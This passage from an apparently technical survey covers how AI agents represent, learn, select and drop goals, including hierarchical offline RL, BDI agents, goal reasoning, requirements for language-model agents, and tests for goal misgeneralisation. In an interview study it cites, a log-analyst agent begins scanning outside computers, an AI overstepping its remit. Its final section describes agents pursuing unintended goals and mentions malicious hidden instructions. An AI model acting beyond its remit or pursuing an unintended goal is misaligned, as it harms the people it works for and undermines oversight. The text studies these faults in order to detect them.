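where the first term is the chance of choosing the wrong subgoal and the second is the chance of stepping the wrong way towards it.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a goal 100 steps away, the first agent is wrong 44% of the time, little better than chance. With subgoals 10 steps away, the second agent is wrong at most 16% of the time. This bound rises to 39% for subgoals either 2 or 50 steps away, because candidate subgoals at 2 steps have nearly the same value, and a subgoal at 50 steps is itself a distant goal. The calculation assumes independent errors at neighbouring positions, which Park and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for a smooth network.

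Their algorithm, HIQL, learns from a fixed dataset of past trajectories. It first trains one value function by minimising

$$|\tau - \mathbf{1}(x<0)|\; x^2, \qquad x = r + \gamma V(s', g) - V(s, g)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(x<0)$ is 1 if $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.9$, an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is equally far too high, so the values move towards the best outcomes in the data. Ordinary Q-learning would also ask for the value of actions that nobody tried, and a fixed dataset gives it no chance to correct a wrong answer.

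Two policies then imitate the data selectively. The high-level policy learns to propose the state that a trajectory reached $k$ steps later. Each example is weighted by $\exp(\beta[V(s_{t+k}, g) - V(s_t, g)])$, so the policy mostly copies stretches that made progress towards the goal $g$. The low-level policy copies single actions, weighted similarly by progress towards the subgoal. The constant $\beta$ sets how selective both policies are.

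In a large maze with a simulated four-legged "ant", HIQL succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 51% for a similar method without subgoals. In a larger maze, the success rates were 53% and 22%. Only the low-level policy needs a record of the actions, so HIQL can also learn from recordings that lack them. When Park and colleagues removed the actions from three-quarters of the recordings, HIQL's success rate was still 89% in the large maze but fell to 38% in the larger one.

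Graph search finds subgoals without a high-level policy. *Search on the Replay Buffer: Bridging Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses stored states as the nodes of a graph. An edge joins two states if the agent expects to get from one to the other quickly, and a shortest-path algorithm picks the states to use as subgoals. One wrong edge, such as one that goes through a wall, can make a whole route unusable. Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, notes that such graphs are hard to build and search when states are continuous and high-dimensional.

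A third approach builds a property of shortest routes into the value function, which is the triangle inequality:

$$d(a, c) \le d(a, b) + d(b, c)$$

If it takes 40 steps to get from the pharmacy to the lift and 60 from the lift to the ward, it takes at most 100 to get from the pharmacy to the ward, even if no recorded trip covers the whole route. The distance back may differ, for instance if there is a one-way door, so mathematicians call $d$ a quasimetric. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tested QRL, a method of this kind. When a simple moving point had to cross a giant maze, QRL succeeded 68% of the time and HIQL 46%. With training data that contained only short trips, QRL still succeeded 50% of the time, while the five other methods scored zero. But with the ant in place of the point, QRL scored 14% and HIQL 65%. Good distances are evidently not enough when the agent must also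 control a complicated body.

### Subgoals that a designer supplies

Leung and colleagues' agent gets its subgoals from a Goal Net. In one test, the agent must enter a locked room through a yellow door or a green one. The Goal Net diagram has two branches, each running from a key to the matching door, and both end at the goal inside the room.

The agent learns with a hierarchical deep Q-network (h-DQN), which has one Q-learning network for each of two policies. The high-level policy chooses the next subgoal based on the full state and the agent's place in the diagram. If reaching a subgoal takes $\tau$ steps and earns $R_\tau$ from the environment on the way, the target for that choice is

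$$R_\tau + \gamma^\tau \max_{g'} Q_{\mathrm{high}}(s', g')$$

The low-level policy, which chooses the moves, earns a reward of 1 for reaching the chosen subgoal and 0 otherwise.

The low-level policy also receives a "goal-augmented" state, which adds a summary of the current situation in the same terms as the goal. In the two-key example, the summary contains the agent's coordinates, which keys it has and which doors it has opened. The network can then compare "has yellow key: no" with the target "has yellow key: yes" instead of inferring the difference from the whole grid. A designer has to define these terms, and a developer has to write the function that computes them.

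An agent on its way to the green key may pick up the yellow one by accident. The low-level policy gets no reward for this, but the algorithm records the yellow key as the high-level choice and uses hindsight relabelling to learn from the moves.

The diagram also guides exploration. If $p$ is the recent success rate of getting from the current subgoal to the chosen one, the low-level policy makes a random move with probability

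$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\max} - (\varepsilon_{\max} - \varepsilon_{\min})\,p$$

With limits of 1 and 0.05, a success rate of 80% gives 24% random moves. The agent therefore keeps experimenting where it still fails and becomes steadier where it succeeds. When the high-level policy explores, it chooses subgoal $i$ with probability

$$\frac{1 - p_i + \rho}{\sum_j (1 - p_j + \rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is a small constant. If the agent gets the yellow key 90% of the time and the green one 40% of the time, and $\rho$ is 0.01, it chooses green in 85% of these cases.

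Leung and colleagues compared the system with a version that lacked the augmented state and with two other methods that use a designer's knowledge. The first, QRM, applies Q-learning to a reward machine and has no separate high-level policy. The second, a deep abstract Q-network (DAQN), has two levels, but its high-level policy receives only an abstract summary of the state.

With the two keys, the Goal Net agent learned fastest. DAQN settled at a lower reward because both keys are the same number of abstract steps from the goal, so it could not identify the closer one. QRM eventually reached a higher reward than DAQN but needed much more practice. It can normally reuse one experience for every state of the reward machine, but here the doors and keys are already part of the environment's state, so it cannot use an experience with the yellow door to learn about the green one.

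The second environment was a set of four 3D rooms, where the agent had to visit a blue and a yellow marker in either order and then a green one. DAQN again did worse because it could not determine which marker to visit first. QRM learned faster than before. In the third environment, the agent had to close a fridge and then switch off the light in one of 30 simulated kitchens. Because the order was fixed, the high-level policies had nothing to learn, and DAQN did about as well as the Goal Net agent. This suggests that much of the Goal Net agent's advantage over DAQN comes from giving its high-level policy the full state.

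The comparison with QRM is less informative. QRM had neither goal-conditioning nor hindsight relabelling, so the Goal Net agent's faster learning may come from those rather than from the diagram. QRM also mostly trained on a reward of 1 for each subgoal, while the test score depended on how quickly the agent finished. Leung and colleagues did strengthen DAQN by giving it relabelling and the diagram's list of permitted subgoals.

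The study included no agent that learned its own subgoals and none that used the same two-level design without a diagram, so it cannot show how much the diagram contributes. It also did not test the exploration rule separately. The agents were evaluated in the same kitchens they trained in. Every diagram was correct, so the effect of a designer forgetting a route is unknown.

Learned and supplied subgoals also work on different scales. A supplied subgoal such as "obtained yellow key" is meaningful to a designer but can be hundreds of steps away, whereas HIQL's learned subgoals are close together and have no particular meaning. Leung and colleagues suggest combining the two, with the designer supplying the main stages and the agent dividing each into smaller steps. For the hospital robot, the goal model would supply "medicine collected", and the agent would learn from the data which corners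 to pass on the way.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Learning from recorded data ("offline" learning) is attractive for a hospital, because an untrained robot can do damage while it practises. OGBench is a benchmark for this setting, with 85 datasets in eight types of simulated environment. In four, a point, an ant or a humanoid crosses a maze, or an ant dribbles a ball. In three, a robot arm rearranges cubes, operates a drawer and a window with locks, or presses buttons to solve a puzzle. In the last, the agent draws pictures with materials such as sand and fire.

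Some datasets test a particular ability. The "stitch" datasets contain only short trips, so the agent may have to join up to eight of them to cross a maze. The "explore" datasets contain mostly random movement. For each task, Park and colleagues averaged the success rate over five test goals. The table shows part of their results for OGBench, in percent. GCBC imitates the data, GCIVL and GCIQL learn values but no subgoals, and CRL is contrastive learning:

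| Task | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Ant, large maze, short trips only | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Point, large maze | 29 | 45 | 34 | 86 | 39 | 58 |
| Point, large maze with teleporters | 25 | 45 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| Arm, two cubes | 1 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
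| Arm, four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm, nine-button puzzle | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

HIQL is the best method in the long mazes with an ant or a humanoid, but it does badly with cubes. QRL has trouble with teleporters, which send the point to one of three exits at random, including a dead end. Methods that rely on fixed travel times treat a lucky jump as a short cut, just as hindsight relabelling overrates the hospital's faulty lift. HIQL's score falls too, but GCIVL learns its values in the same way and its score does not fall, so biased values cannot fully explain HIQL's drop.

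Collecting more data does not solve the problem of distant goals. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested offline methods on datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many of the methods stopped improving well below the maximum score, and further experiments pointed to the long horizon as the cause. Techniques that shortened the horizon helped substantially, and SHARSA, a simple new method that does this, improved most with more data.

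Counting time in larger units can shorten the horizon. OTA, a 2025 extension of HIQL that Zhang reviews, updates the high-level values over stretches of many steps. If a stretch lasts 25 steps and the discount applies once per stretch, a goal 500 steps away is 20 stretches away. Progress of one stretch then changes the value by about 0.008 instead of almost nothing.

Zhang's own method, RSIQL, has no subgoals at test time but adds rewards during training. Each step normally costs 1. RSIQL removes this cost if a separate value function estimates that the state $k$ steps later in the trajectory is sufficiently closer to the goal:

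$$\bar V(s_{t+k}, g) - \bar V(s_t, g) > \delta\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

The experiments used $k = 25$ and $\delta = 0.6$. RSIQL did better on average than GCIQL and was competitive with the hierarchical methods.

The rule works over a shorter distance than it appears to. Suppose the values are exact and the trajectory takes the shortest route, with $s_{t+k}$ at $m$ steps from the goal. The left side is then $\gamma^m (1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$, and the condition reduces to $\gamma^m > \delta$. With a discount factor of 0.99, $m$ can be at most 50. The extra rewards therefore begin about 75 steps from the goal, and an agent 500 steps away gets none nearby. A discount factor of 0.999 would raise the limit on $m$ to about 510. Because the rule uses discounted values to detect progress, it still has the problem it is meant to solve.

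### What a goal's encoding has to preserve

HIQL's poor results with cubes are surprising because it takes both its policies from the same kind of value function as GCIVL, which scored 36% with two cubes, compared with HIQL's 6%. One difference is that HIQL's high-level policy outputs each subgoal as a short code taken from an intermediate layer of the value network, rather than as a full state, which could be an entire image.

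Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, showed what such a code can lose. In the hospital corridor, a robot in cell 3 is one step from both cell 2 and cell 4. A code that stores only the distance gives the correct value for both destinations but does not tell the robot which way to go. Hyeon and colleagues call a code $Z$ "action-sufficient" if

$$I(A; G \mid S, Z) = 0$$

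Here $A$ is the best action, $G$ the goal, $S$ the state and $I$ the mutual information. The condition means that someone who knows the state and the code would learn nothing more about the best action from seeing the goal. If cells 2 and 4 are equally likely destinations, the distance-only code omits exactly one bit: whether to go left or right.

To separate this problem from bad planning, they gave the low-level policy perfect subgoals from an optimal trajectory. With the value network's code it still failed much more often than with a code trained together with the policy, even though the values rose correctly along the route. Training the code with the policy pushes it to keep whatever the actions depend on. The next table shows the success rates, in percent, of HIQL with OTA's value updates and either code, alongside GCIQL:

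| Task | Code from values | Code from policy | GCIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26 | 42 | 69 |
| Three cubes | 16 | 41 | 30 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Drawer, window and cube | 56 | 78 | 53 |

The new code helped on every task, most of all with four cubes, where almost nothing had worked before. With two cubes, a policy without subgoals was still better. Passing on the raw subgoal preserves all the information but scored only 27% with two cubes, because the high-level policy then has to predict the many irrelevant details in a full state. A good code therefore has to be easy to predict as well as sufficient.

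*DAGR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness in methods without subgoals. Many of them encode the goal independently of the current state, so the encoding cannot indicate what remains to be done. DAGR adjusts an existing encoding, Dual, according to the state. This raised success from 28% to 82% in the large ant maze and from 3% to 62% in the large humanoid maze. It lowered success from 60% to 35% with two cubes, where the best action depends on which cube to move first rather than on a simple offset between state and goal.

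DAGR is named after a mechanism that directs attention to differences between the state and the goal. In Lei and colleagues' tests, removing this mechanism left the score in the large ant maze at 85%, while removing the gates, which keep the adjustment small, reduced it to 60%. Better encoding also has limits over long distances. In the giant ant maze, DAGR scored 4%, while HIQL, which uses subgoals, scored 65%.

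### Goals that are neither too easy nor too hard

An agent that collects its own data must also decide which goals to attempt. If a new robot picks destinations at random in a large hospital, it will fail to reach most of them and learn little from each failure. Hindsight relabelling helps, but the robot still spends its time attempting randomly chosen goals.

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) proposed practising goals of intermediate difficulty, defined as those that the current policy reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. After each round of practice, its Goal GAN algorithm labels every goal by whether its success rate was in this range. A discriminator network learns to recognise suitable goals, and a generator network learns to produce new ones that the discriminator classifies as suitable. The next round mixes these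 with some older goals, so that the agent does not forget how to reach them. As the policy improves, harder goals come into the range.

Florensa and colleagues aim to maximise what they call coverage, the average probability of success over all the goals that matter. In tests with a simulated ant, the method needed less practice than drawing goals uniformly. Results were much the same with any lower threshold below 25% and any upper threshold above 75%. Because coverage is an average, a robot that always reaches nine wards and never the tenth has the same coverage as one that reaches each of the ten 90% of the time.

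The method assumes that the agent can learn to reach every feasible goal reliably. If a ward's door opens at random on half of all visits, the success rate will stay at 50%, so the ward will always count as a good goal to practise. The problem is worse with the Goal Net exploration rule, which gives the greatest weight to a subgoal behind a permanently locked door because its success rate is zero.

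### Goals that produce progress

Learning progress avoids both problems by measuring improvement instead of difficulty. For goal $n$, it is the fall in the average error $\bar e_n$ over the last $\tau$ steps:

$$\mathrm{LP}_n(t) = \bar e_n(t - \tau) - \bar e_n(t)$$

If the robot's failure rate for one ward falls from 60% to 40%, the progress is 0.2. Progress is about zero for the locked door and the random door, so the robot moves on to other goals. The CURIOUS agent (2019) uses this measure of progress to choose between groups of goals. It also returns to groups where its success is declining, which protects against forgetting.

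*Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) applies learning progress to agents that invent their own skills. A separate network, the discriminator, predicts which skill the agent is practising from the agent's states, and the agent earns reward when the prediction is right. An earlier method that learned which skills to practise ended up using only a few, so its successor chose skills uniformly at random. Diversity Progress scores each skill by how much practising it improves the discriminator's predictions across all the skills.

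In three simulated environments, the new method kept a broad range of skills in use. After 100 rounds of practice with a simulated cheetah, its 20 skills were easier to tell apart than the uniform method's. This evidence is weak because Lintunen and colleagues judged the difference from a plot of the skills, and both methods eventually learned distinguishable skills. Their illustration of how the agent shifts between skills comes from a single training run.

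### Goals that a language model proposes

A success rate doesn't show which goals are useful later. A language model may be able to provide this information in advance, for instance that a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. Earlier systems queried a language model for new goals throughout training, which is slow. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead used DeepSeek-R1 to write a reusable program that turns a description of the current situation into a few goals with priorities. The model revises the priorities every two million steps. A second model lists the actions relevant to each goal, and the system blocks the others for part of the training.

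They tested this system, SGRL, on Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements. The results after five million steps were:

| Method | Score (%) | Reward | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRL | 33.8 | 13.0 | 1,850 |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5 | 12.3 | 30 |
| ELLM | 28.4 | 12.2 | 90 |
| PPO, no language model | 24.8 | 11.9 | 13,530 |

SGRL was the only one of the four to collect a diamond, the hardest achievement. Its lead is larger in score than in reward because the score favours rare successes. If $\varrho_i$ is the success rate for achievement $i$ in percent, the score is

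$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22} \log(1 + \varrho_i)\right) - 1$$

Raising a success rate from 0% to 1% counts as much as raising one from 49% to 99%, because both double $1 + \varrho_i$.

Comparing the methods by number of steps also favours SGRL, because its steps take longer. At the speeds in the table, SGRL takes about 45 minutes to run five million steps and PPO takes about six, so PPO could run over 36 million steps in the time SGRL needs. Qi and colleagues do not report a comparison at equal time. The number of steps matters more on a real robot, where each step takes time and causes wear. But the language model would also know less about a robot's task than about a game whose rules and crafting requirements are described in the prompt.

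Further tests compared versions of SGRL after ten million steps. The full system scored 43.9%, but only 35.3% without the priorities. It scored 40.0% without any blocking of actions, and lower still, at 38.5%, with strict blocking throughout training. The language model's advice about what to aim for was therefore more useful than its advice about which actions to rule out.

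## Adopting, suspending and dropping goals at run time

While a hospital robot is working, a bed can block its corridor, the ward can cancel an order, or its battery can run low. The robot must then decide whether to keep, suspend or drop its current goal. The main approach to programming such decisions is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which dates from the 1980s.

### How a BDI agent works

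A BDI agent's beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings. Its desires are what most agent languages call goals. Its intentions are the goals it has committed to, each with a plan under way. A developer writes the plans in advance as rules. Each rule has a trigger, a context condition that the agent must believe, and a list of steps:

| Trigger | Context condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|
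| Deliver medicine | The robot is working normally | Load the medicine, reach the ward door, enter the ward |
| Deliver medicine | A porter is on duty | Call the porter and hand over the job |
| Reach the ward door | The corridor is clear | Drive along the corridor |
| Reach the ward door | The detour is open | Drive along the detour |

The agent then repeats a cycle, which de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, divide into four steps:

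1. Collect new events. Some come from outside, such as an order from the ward, and others from the agent's own plans, such as a new subgoal.
2. Update the beliefs with the latest sensor readings.
3. For each event, find a rule with a matching trigger and a true context condition. An outside event starts a new intention. A plan for a subgoal goes on top of the intention that needs it.
4. Execute the next step of the top plan in one intention. The step either acts on the world or posts another subgoal.

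After the robot receives an order, its intention is a stack with "deliver medicine" at the bottom. The robot adds a plan for "reach the ward door" only after loading the medicine, so its choice of route depends on its beliefs at that moment.

An agent can have several intentions at once. Suppose the robot also has the goal of keeping its battery charged, and a charge below 20% triggers a plan to drive to the charger in cell 1. Some BDI languages execute one step of each intention in turn. The robot would then alternate between moving right for the delivery and left for the charger until its battery ran out. A better scheduler suspends the delivery and resumes it after charging. Suspension also suits a goal that is temporarily impossible, as Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues (2020) explain in *Agent programming in the cognitive era*.

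### When to give up

The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose work inspired BDI agents, argued that people use their intentions to filter out incompatible goals and plans. They usually reconsider an intention only after a significant change. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned this idea of commitment into logic in 1990. In their account, an agent that has adopted the goal $p$ for the reason $q$ must keep it until

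$$\mathsf{Bel}\,p \;\;\lor\;\; \mathsf{Bel}\,\Box\neg p \;\;\lor\;\; \mathsf{Bel}\,\neg q$$

$\mathsf{Bel}$ means "the agent believes that". The robot may therefore drop its delivery goal when it believes that the medicine is in the ward, that the medicine can never get there, or that the ward staff no longer want it. A blocked corridor is not a reason to drop the goal if there is another route.

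All three conditions depend on the robot's beliefs, so a faulty sensor can make it drop the goal while the medicine is still aboard. A robot that never concludes that delivery is impossible can keep trying indefinitely.

Agent languages implement only parts of this account. An agent drops a goal that is a state, such as "medicine in the ward", when it believes that the state holds. But no change of belief cancels a goal that is an activity, such as "drive to cell 5", so the robot keeps driving even after a porter has delivered the medicine. Some languages let the developer add a failure condition for when a goal is impossible or irrelevant. De Silva and colleagues point out that most languages offer no help with deciding whether to adopt a goal.

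### Agents that formulate their own goals

Goal reasoning addresses that gap. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) defines it as the process by which agents continually reason about the goals they are pursuing, and may change them as a result. It is useful when no human operator is constantly available and nobody can specify the right goal for every situation. If a developer could supply a complete function from states to goals, the agent would only have to look up its goal.

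One version, goal-driven autonomy, starts with a planner that produces both a plan and the states that the agent should expect after each action. While the plan runs, the agent repeats four steps:

1. Compare what it observes with what it expected, to detect a discrepancy.
2. Generate an explanation for the discrepancy.
3. Formulate a new goal in response.
4. Choose which of its pending goals to pursue next.

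In *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, Roberts, Vattam and colleagues illustrate the benefit of changing goals at run time with an underwater vehicle that is measuring the sea's salt content when a ship approaches. A vehicle that can only replan would look for a safer way to continue measuring, while one capable of goal reasoning could instead contact the ship, hide from it, or return to report it.

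To find new goals, an agent called M-ARTUE scores every possible goal for social value, exploration and opportunity, with weights that depend on how urgent each need is. In a preliminary study, it performed about as well as a version with hand-written knowledge of the test domain.

### The life cycle of a goal

Roberts and colleagues also set out the stages that a goal passes through:

| Stage | The robot's delivery goal |
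|---|---|
| Formulated | An order has created the goal |
| Selected | The robot has decided to pursue this order |
| Expanded | The planner has found two routes |
| Committed | The robot has chosen the corridor |
| Dispatched | The robot is on its way |
| Evaluated | Something has happened, and the robot is assessing its effect |
| Finished | The medicine is in the ward |

After evaluating a blocked corridor, the robot can continue, repair its plan, return to the expansion stage and plan again, defer the goal, or replace it with a new one. It can drop a goal at any stage between formulated and finished.

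To choose among these responses, the robot compares its goals by priority, progress through the life cycle, and "inertia", a bias against changing a goal it has already devoted resources to. A sufficiently important goal can outweigh this form of commitment.

Roberts and colleagues show that this choice is itself a Markov decision process. Its state $M$ is the agent's record of all its goals, and its actions are the possible responses $r$:

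$$V^*(M) = \max_r \Big[\mathit{rew}(M, r) + \gamma \sum_{M'} T(M, r, M')\, V^*(M')\Big]$$

Suppose the loaded robot is in cell 3, the reward for delivery is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. A detour of eight moves is worth $0.9^7$, or 0.48. Waiting leads to a clear corridor with probability $p$ at each step, and a clear corridor is worth 0.9. The value $W$ of waiting therefore satisfies

$$W = 0.9\,\big[0.9\,p + (1-p)\,W\big]$$

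If staff move the bed with probability 0.2 per step, $W$ is 0.58 and the robot should wait. If the probability is 0.1, $W$ is 0.43 and it should take the detour. To choose correctly, the robot has to be given this probability or learn it.

### Goal models that keep a history

A KAOS or i* diagram represents "deliver medicine" as a single goal, but a robot makes many deliveries, some finished and some under way. *Runtime Goal Models*, by Dalpiaz, Borgida and colleagues, treats each delivery as a separate instance of the goal with its own state: initial, running, waiting, succeeded or failed.

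The analyst first adds notes to the diagram about order and repetition. For the robot, two of these could be

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Deliver} &= \text{Load}\,;\ \text{ReachDoor}\,;\ \text{EnterWard} \\
\text{ReachDoor} &= \mathrm{try}(\text{Corridor})\ ?\ \mathrm{skip} : \text{Detour}
\end{aligned}
$$

A semicolon means "followed by". The second line means that the robot tries the corridor and takes the detour only if that fails. While the system runs, an algorithm reads a log of events and updates the tree from the bottom up. If the corridor attempt fails, "reach door" keeps running, because its note allows for the failure. If the detour then succeeds, so does "reach door". If the detour fails too, the failure passes up to the delivery.

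Small choices in these notes can determine whether a goal counts as failed. In the paper's main example, a meeting scheduler emails several participants. If one email fails, the whole emailing goal fails, even while the system is still sending another. The notes allow for a missing reply but not a failed email. A hospital that described a round of ten deliveries this way would count the whole round as failed after one failed delivery.

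The method monitors a system but does not repair it. Dalpiaz and colleagues demonstrated it by working through scenarios, not on a deployed system, and they leave resolving ambiguous logs to other methods.

### A bed in the corridor

The loaded robot is in cell 3 when somebody leaves a bed in cell 4.

If the robot is a BDI agent, it brakes and its plan to drive along the corridor fails. It looks for another rule for reaching the door and finds the detour. If the detour is closed, it backtracks to the goal "deliver medicine" and calls the porter. If no porter is on duty, the delivery fails.

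Languages differ in when they check the context conditions of these alternatives. JACK can check them when the goal first arises and store the results, so the robot might try a detour that has since closed. CAN checks again after a failure but does not retry a plan that has failed, so the robot would ignore the corridor even if staff had moved the bed. A more complete method would retry the plan once the cause of the failure was gone.

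A robot using goal-driven autonomy expects to be in cell 4 but finds that it is still in cell 3. It infers that a bed is in the way, although a jammed wheel would cause the same discrepancy. It formulates the goal "cell 4 is clear", suspends the delivery and plans a call to the porter. If the wheel is jammed instead, the porter will find no bed to move.

A goal-conditioned policy receives "cell 5" as its goal for the whole episode. If it learned in an empty corridor, it has learned to move right from cell 3. When the robot brakes, its observation stays the same, so the policy keeps choosing right until time runs out. Training with beds and detours could teach it to turn back, perhaps even in situations that no rule-writer had foreseen. But the policy cannot replace its goal with "cell 4 is clear". A hierarchical policy can change its subgoals, but not its final goal. Another component would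 have to change that goal, and the new goal would have to be in the policy's goal space.

| Agent | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|
| BDI | Plans for each goal, alternatives in case they fail, and conditions for using them |
| Goal-driven autonomy | A model of what actions and outside events do, a planner, possible explanations, and a way to formulate and rank goals |
| Goal-conditioned policy | A goal space, a reward, and training that includes blocked corridors |

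### Learning parts of the agent

Researchers have tried to use machine learning to reduce what developers must write by hand. Erduran's *Machine Learning for Cognitive BDI Agents* lists 33 such systems, 26 of them with only a single agent. These systems usually learn to choose between plans. Singh and colleagues, for example, give each plan a decision tree that estimates its probability of success from past attempts in similar situations. The hospital robot could learn in this way that the corridor plan often fails at lunchtime, even though the developer's context condition refers only to beds.

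Other systems use reinforcement learning. Norling used Q-learning to learn rules for finding a path through a grid. Broekens and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose which rule an agent written in the language GOAL should apply next, based on the available rules and the number of active goals. Pulawski and colleagues trained two BDI agents against each other in a grid world, one trying to achieve its goals and the other trying to stop it. Wan and colleagues combined Q-learning with the agent language AgentSpeak and found that communication slowed down while the agent explored.

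The evidence that learning helps is limited. According to Erduran, most of this work consists of demonstrations with preliminary results, and the test environments are usually simple. None of the 33 systems has goal selection as its listed objective, and Erduran identifies goal-level learning as a research gap.

Some researchers in goal reasoning have tried to fill this gap. Aha mentions a 2013 system that used reinforcement learning to choose goals for each type of unit in a strategy game, and another that learned a function from states to goals by questioning an expert. Ginter (2023), in *Using Reinforcement Learning as Goal Selector in Goal Reasoning*, applied reinforcement learning to the RoboCup Logistics League, where two teams of robots compete to fill orders in a model factory. The existing system chose goals by hand-written criteria. In Ginter's design, a learned policy chooses from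 a list of possible goals based on the factory's current state, and the goal-reasoning system still expands each goal into subgoals or a plan.

This division of labour is sensible because the developer still decides which goals are possible, and only their ranking is learned from experience. However, a policy that chooses the goal for every state is the kind of lookup that Aha contrasts with goal reasoning. It can be wrong in situations that did not occur in training, like the policy that drives into the blocked corridor.

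### Goals for language-model agents

A language-model agent usually receives its standing goals as text in a system prompt, and a user adds specific requests. Its tools determine what it can do to meet these goals and requests, and each tool comes with a written description of its purpose. A hospital could give such an agent the instruction "arrange deliveries promptly, and never send medicine without an order", along with tools for checking orders and dispatching the robot.

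*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 practitioners about how teams decide what to put in these prompts. Its theory, BARD, describes a loop in which a team works out what is needed, builds an agent, evaluates its behaviour, and discovers requirements that nobody had written down. One team told its agent to act as a log analyst, and the agent began writing scripts to scan outside computers, so a team member proposed rewriting the whole prompt. The prompt therefore both states the requirement and implements it, whereas traditional methods keep the two separate. The loop is common but not universal, and one participant's small project worked well from a simple specification written at the start.

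Cannavale and colleagues argue that KAOS and Tropos do not fit these agents well, because both assume a rational agent whose reasoning an engineer has designed. They also distinguish BARD from work on requirements at run time, where software adapts automatically to an uncertain environment. In BARD, the uncertainty is in the agent's own behaviour, and people revise the requirements during development.

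Yu and Zhao (2026), in *4D-ARE*, reach a similar conclusion, which they summarise as "adapt, not adopt". They had built an agent to help bank managers review staff performance. When a manager asked why a region had met only 80% of its target, the agent listed figures but did not explain the cause. Their method specifies which questions the agent should handle, how causes lead to results, which data it needs, when it should interpret and when it should recommend, and what it must not do. These specifications become a system prompt and tool settings. The evidence so far comes from one pilot at a bank, and Yu and Zhao call it preliminary.

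Some of their objections to older methods are too strong. They argue that goal-oriented methods assume consistent agents and treat obstacles as exceptions, while language-model agents need prohibitions as primary constraints. But KAOS has always included Avoid goals, and it assigns goals to nurses and passengers, who are also inconsistent. An analyst could treat "the language model never dispatches medicine without an order" as an assumption, like the nurse's goal of opening the door, and estimate how often it holds. Their objection about the form of the result is stronger, because KAOS produces conditions on operations rather than a prompt.

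Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, applied i*, with little change, to an existing agent framework called ZeroClaw. The method looks for tasks that serve a function and also affect a quality. For example, the agent must call the language model to do its work, but doing so can raise costs and make the agent less secure, less reliable and harder to monitor. Yu found 28 such combinations, then searched the framework's 200 source files for code that dealt with each concern. Rate limiting, which caps how often the agent can act, had three separate implementations spread over 29 files. In a small reconstruction, Yu replaced about 195 lines of this code with eight one-line annotations that share one component.

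Yu also used the goal model to identify two concerns, a complete record of the agent's actions and protection against malicious instructions hidden in its input, and lists both as absent from the code. Yet the paper reports that the latest version added some protection against such instructions, so "absent" seems to mean that no single module handles it. Yu studied only one framework, and another analyst might have drawn a different goal model.

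These findings are compatible because they concern different parts of an agent. Yu modelled the ordinary software around the language model, where the older methods' assumptions still hold. BARD and 4D-ARE are about what the model does with its instructions. A BDI interpreter can check a goal's failure condition on every cycle, but a language model may not follow a prompt instruction such as "stop if the ward cancels the order".

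A runtime goal model could help here because it needs only a log of events and does not depend on how the agent makes decisions. If the hospital logged each tool call as an event, the monitor could flag a dispatch that came before the order check. To prevent the dispatch, the hospital would have to build that check into the tool.

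## Testing whether an agent pursues the intended goal

A log records what an agent did, not what it would have done in a different building. An agent that has behaved well so far may still have one of three faults, and each needs its own test:

| Fault | Robot example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The stated goal is not what people want | The robot leaves the medicine in the ward, where any visitor can take it | Show staff behaviour that meets the stated goal, and ask whether they would accept it |
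| The reward does not match the stated goal | A camera mistakes a shadow for medicine, so an empty robot earns the reward | Check the goal without using the reward, and look for attempts that scored well but failed |
| The policy learned something else that earned the same reward in training | The ward was always the rightmost cell, so the robot learned to go right when carrying medicine | Change what was constant in training |

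Testing in the training environment can reveal a badly stated goal or a faulty reward. A policy that has learned the wrong goal is harder to detect there, because it earns the full reward and achieves the stated goal every time. In new conditions, however, the agent competently pursues a different goal from the one its designers meant to teach, a fault called goal misgeneralisation.

### The ward moves to cell 4

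Suppose the corridor robot can now stand still as well as move, and its input includes the ward's cell number, which was 5 throughout training. A policy that heads for the ward delivers the medicine in six moves and earns 0.59. A policy that ignores the number and goes right whenever it is carrying medicine does the same. More training in the same corridor cannot distinguish between the two policies, because they take the same actions.

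When the ward moves to cell 4, the go-right robot drives through it and ends up against the wall in cell 5. A test that counts a delivery as soon as the robot enters the ward would miss this wherever the ward was, because a robot that goes right from cell 1 enters all the other cells. Testers could require the robot to stop at the ward, which is stricter, much as occupancy is a stricter measure than success rate. They could also put the medicine in cell 5 and the ward in cell 2, so that the robot picks up the medicine and pushes against the wall until time runs out.

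In the best-known real case, published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. They rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

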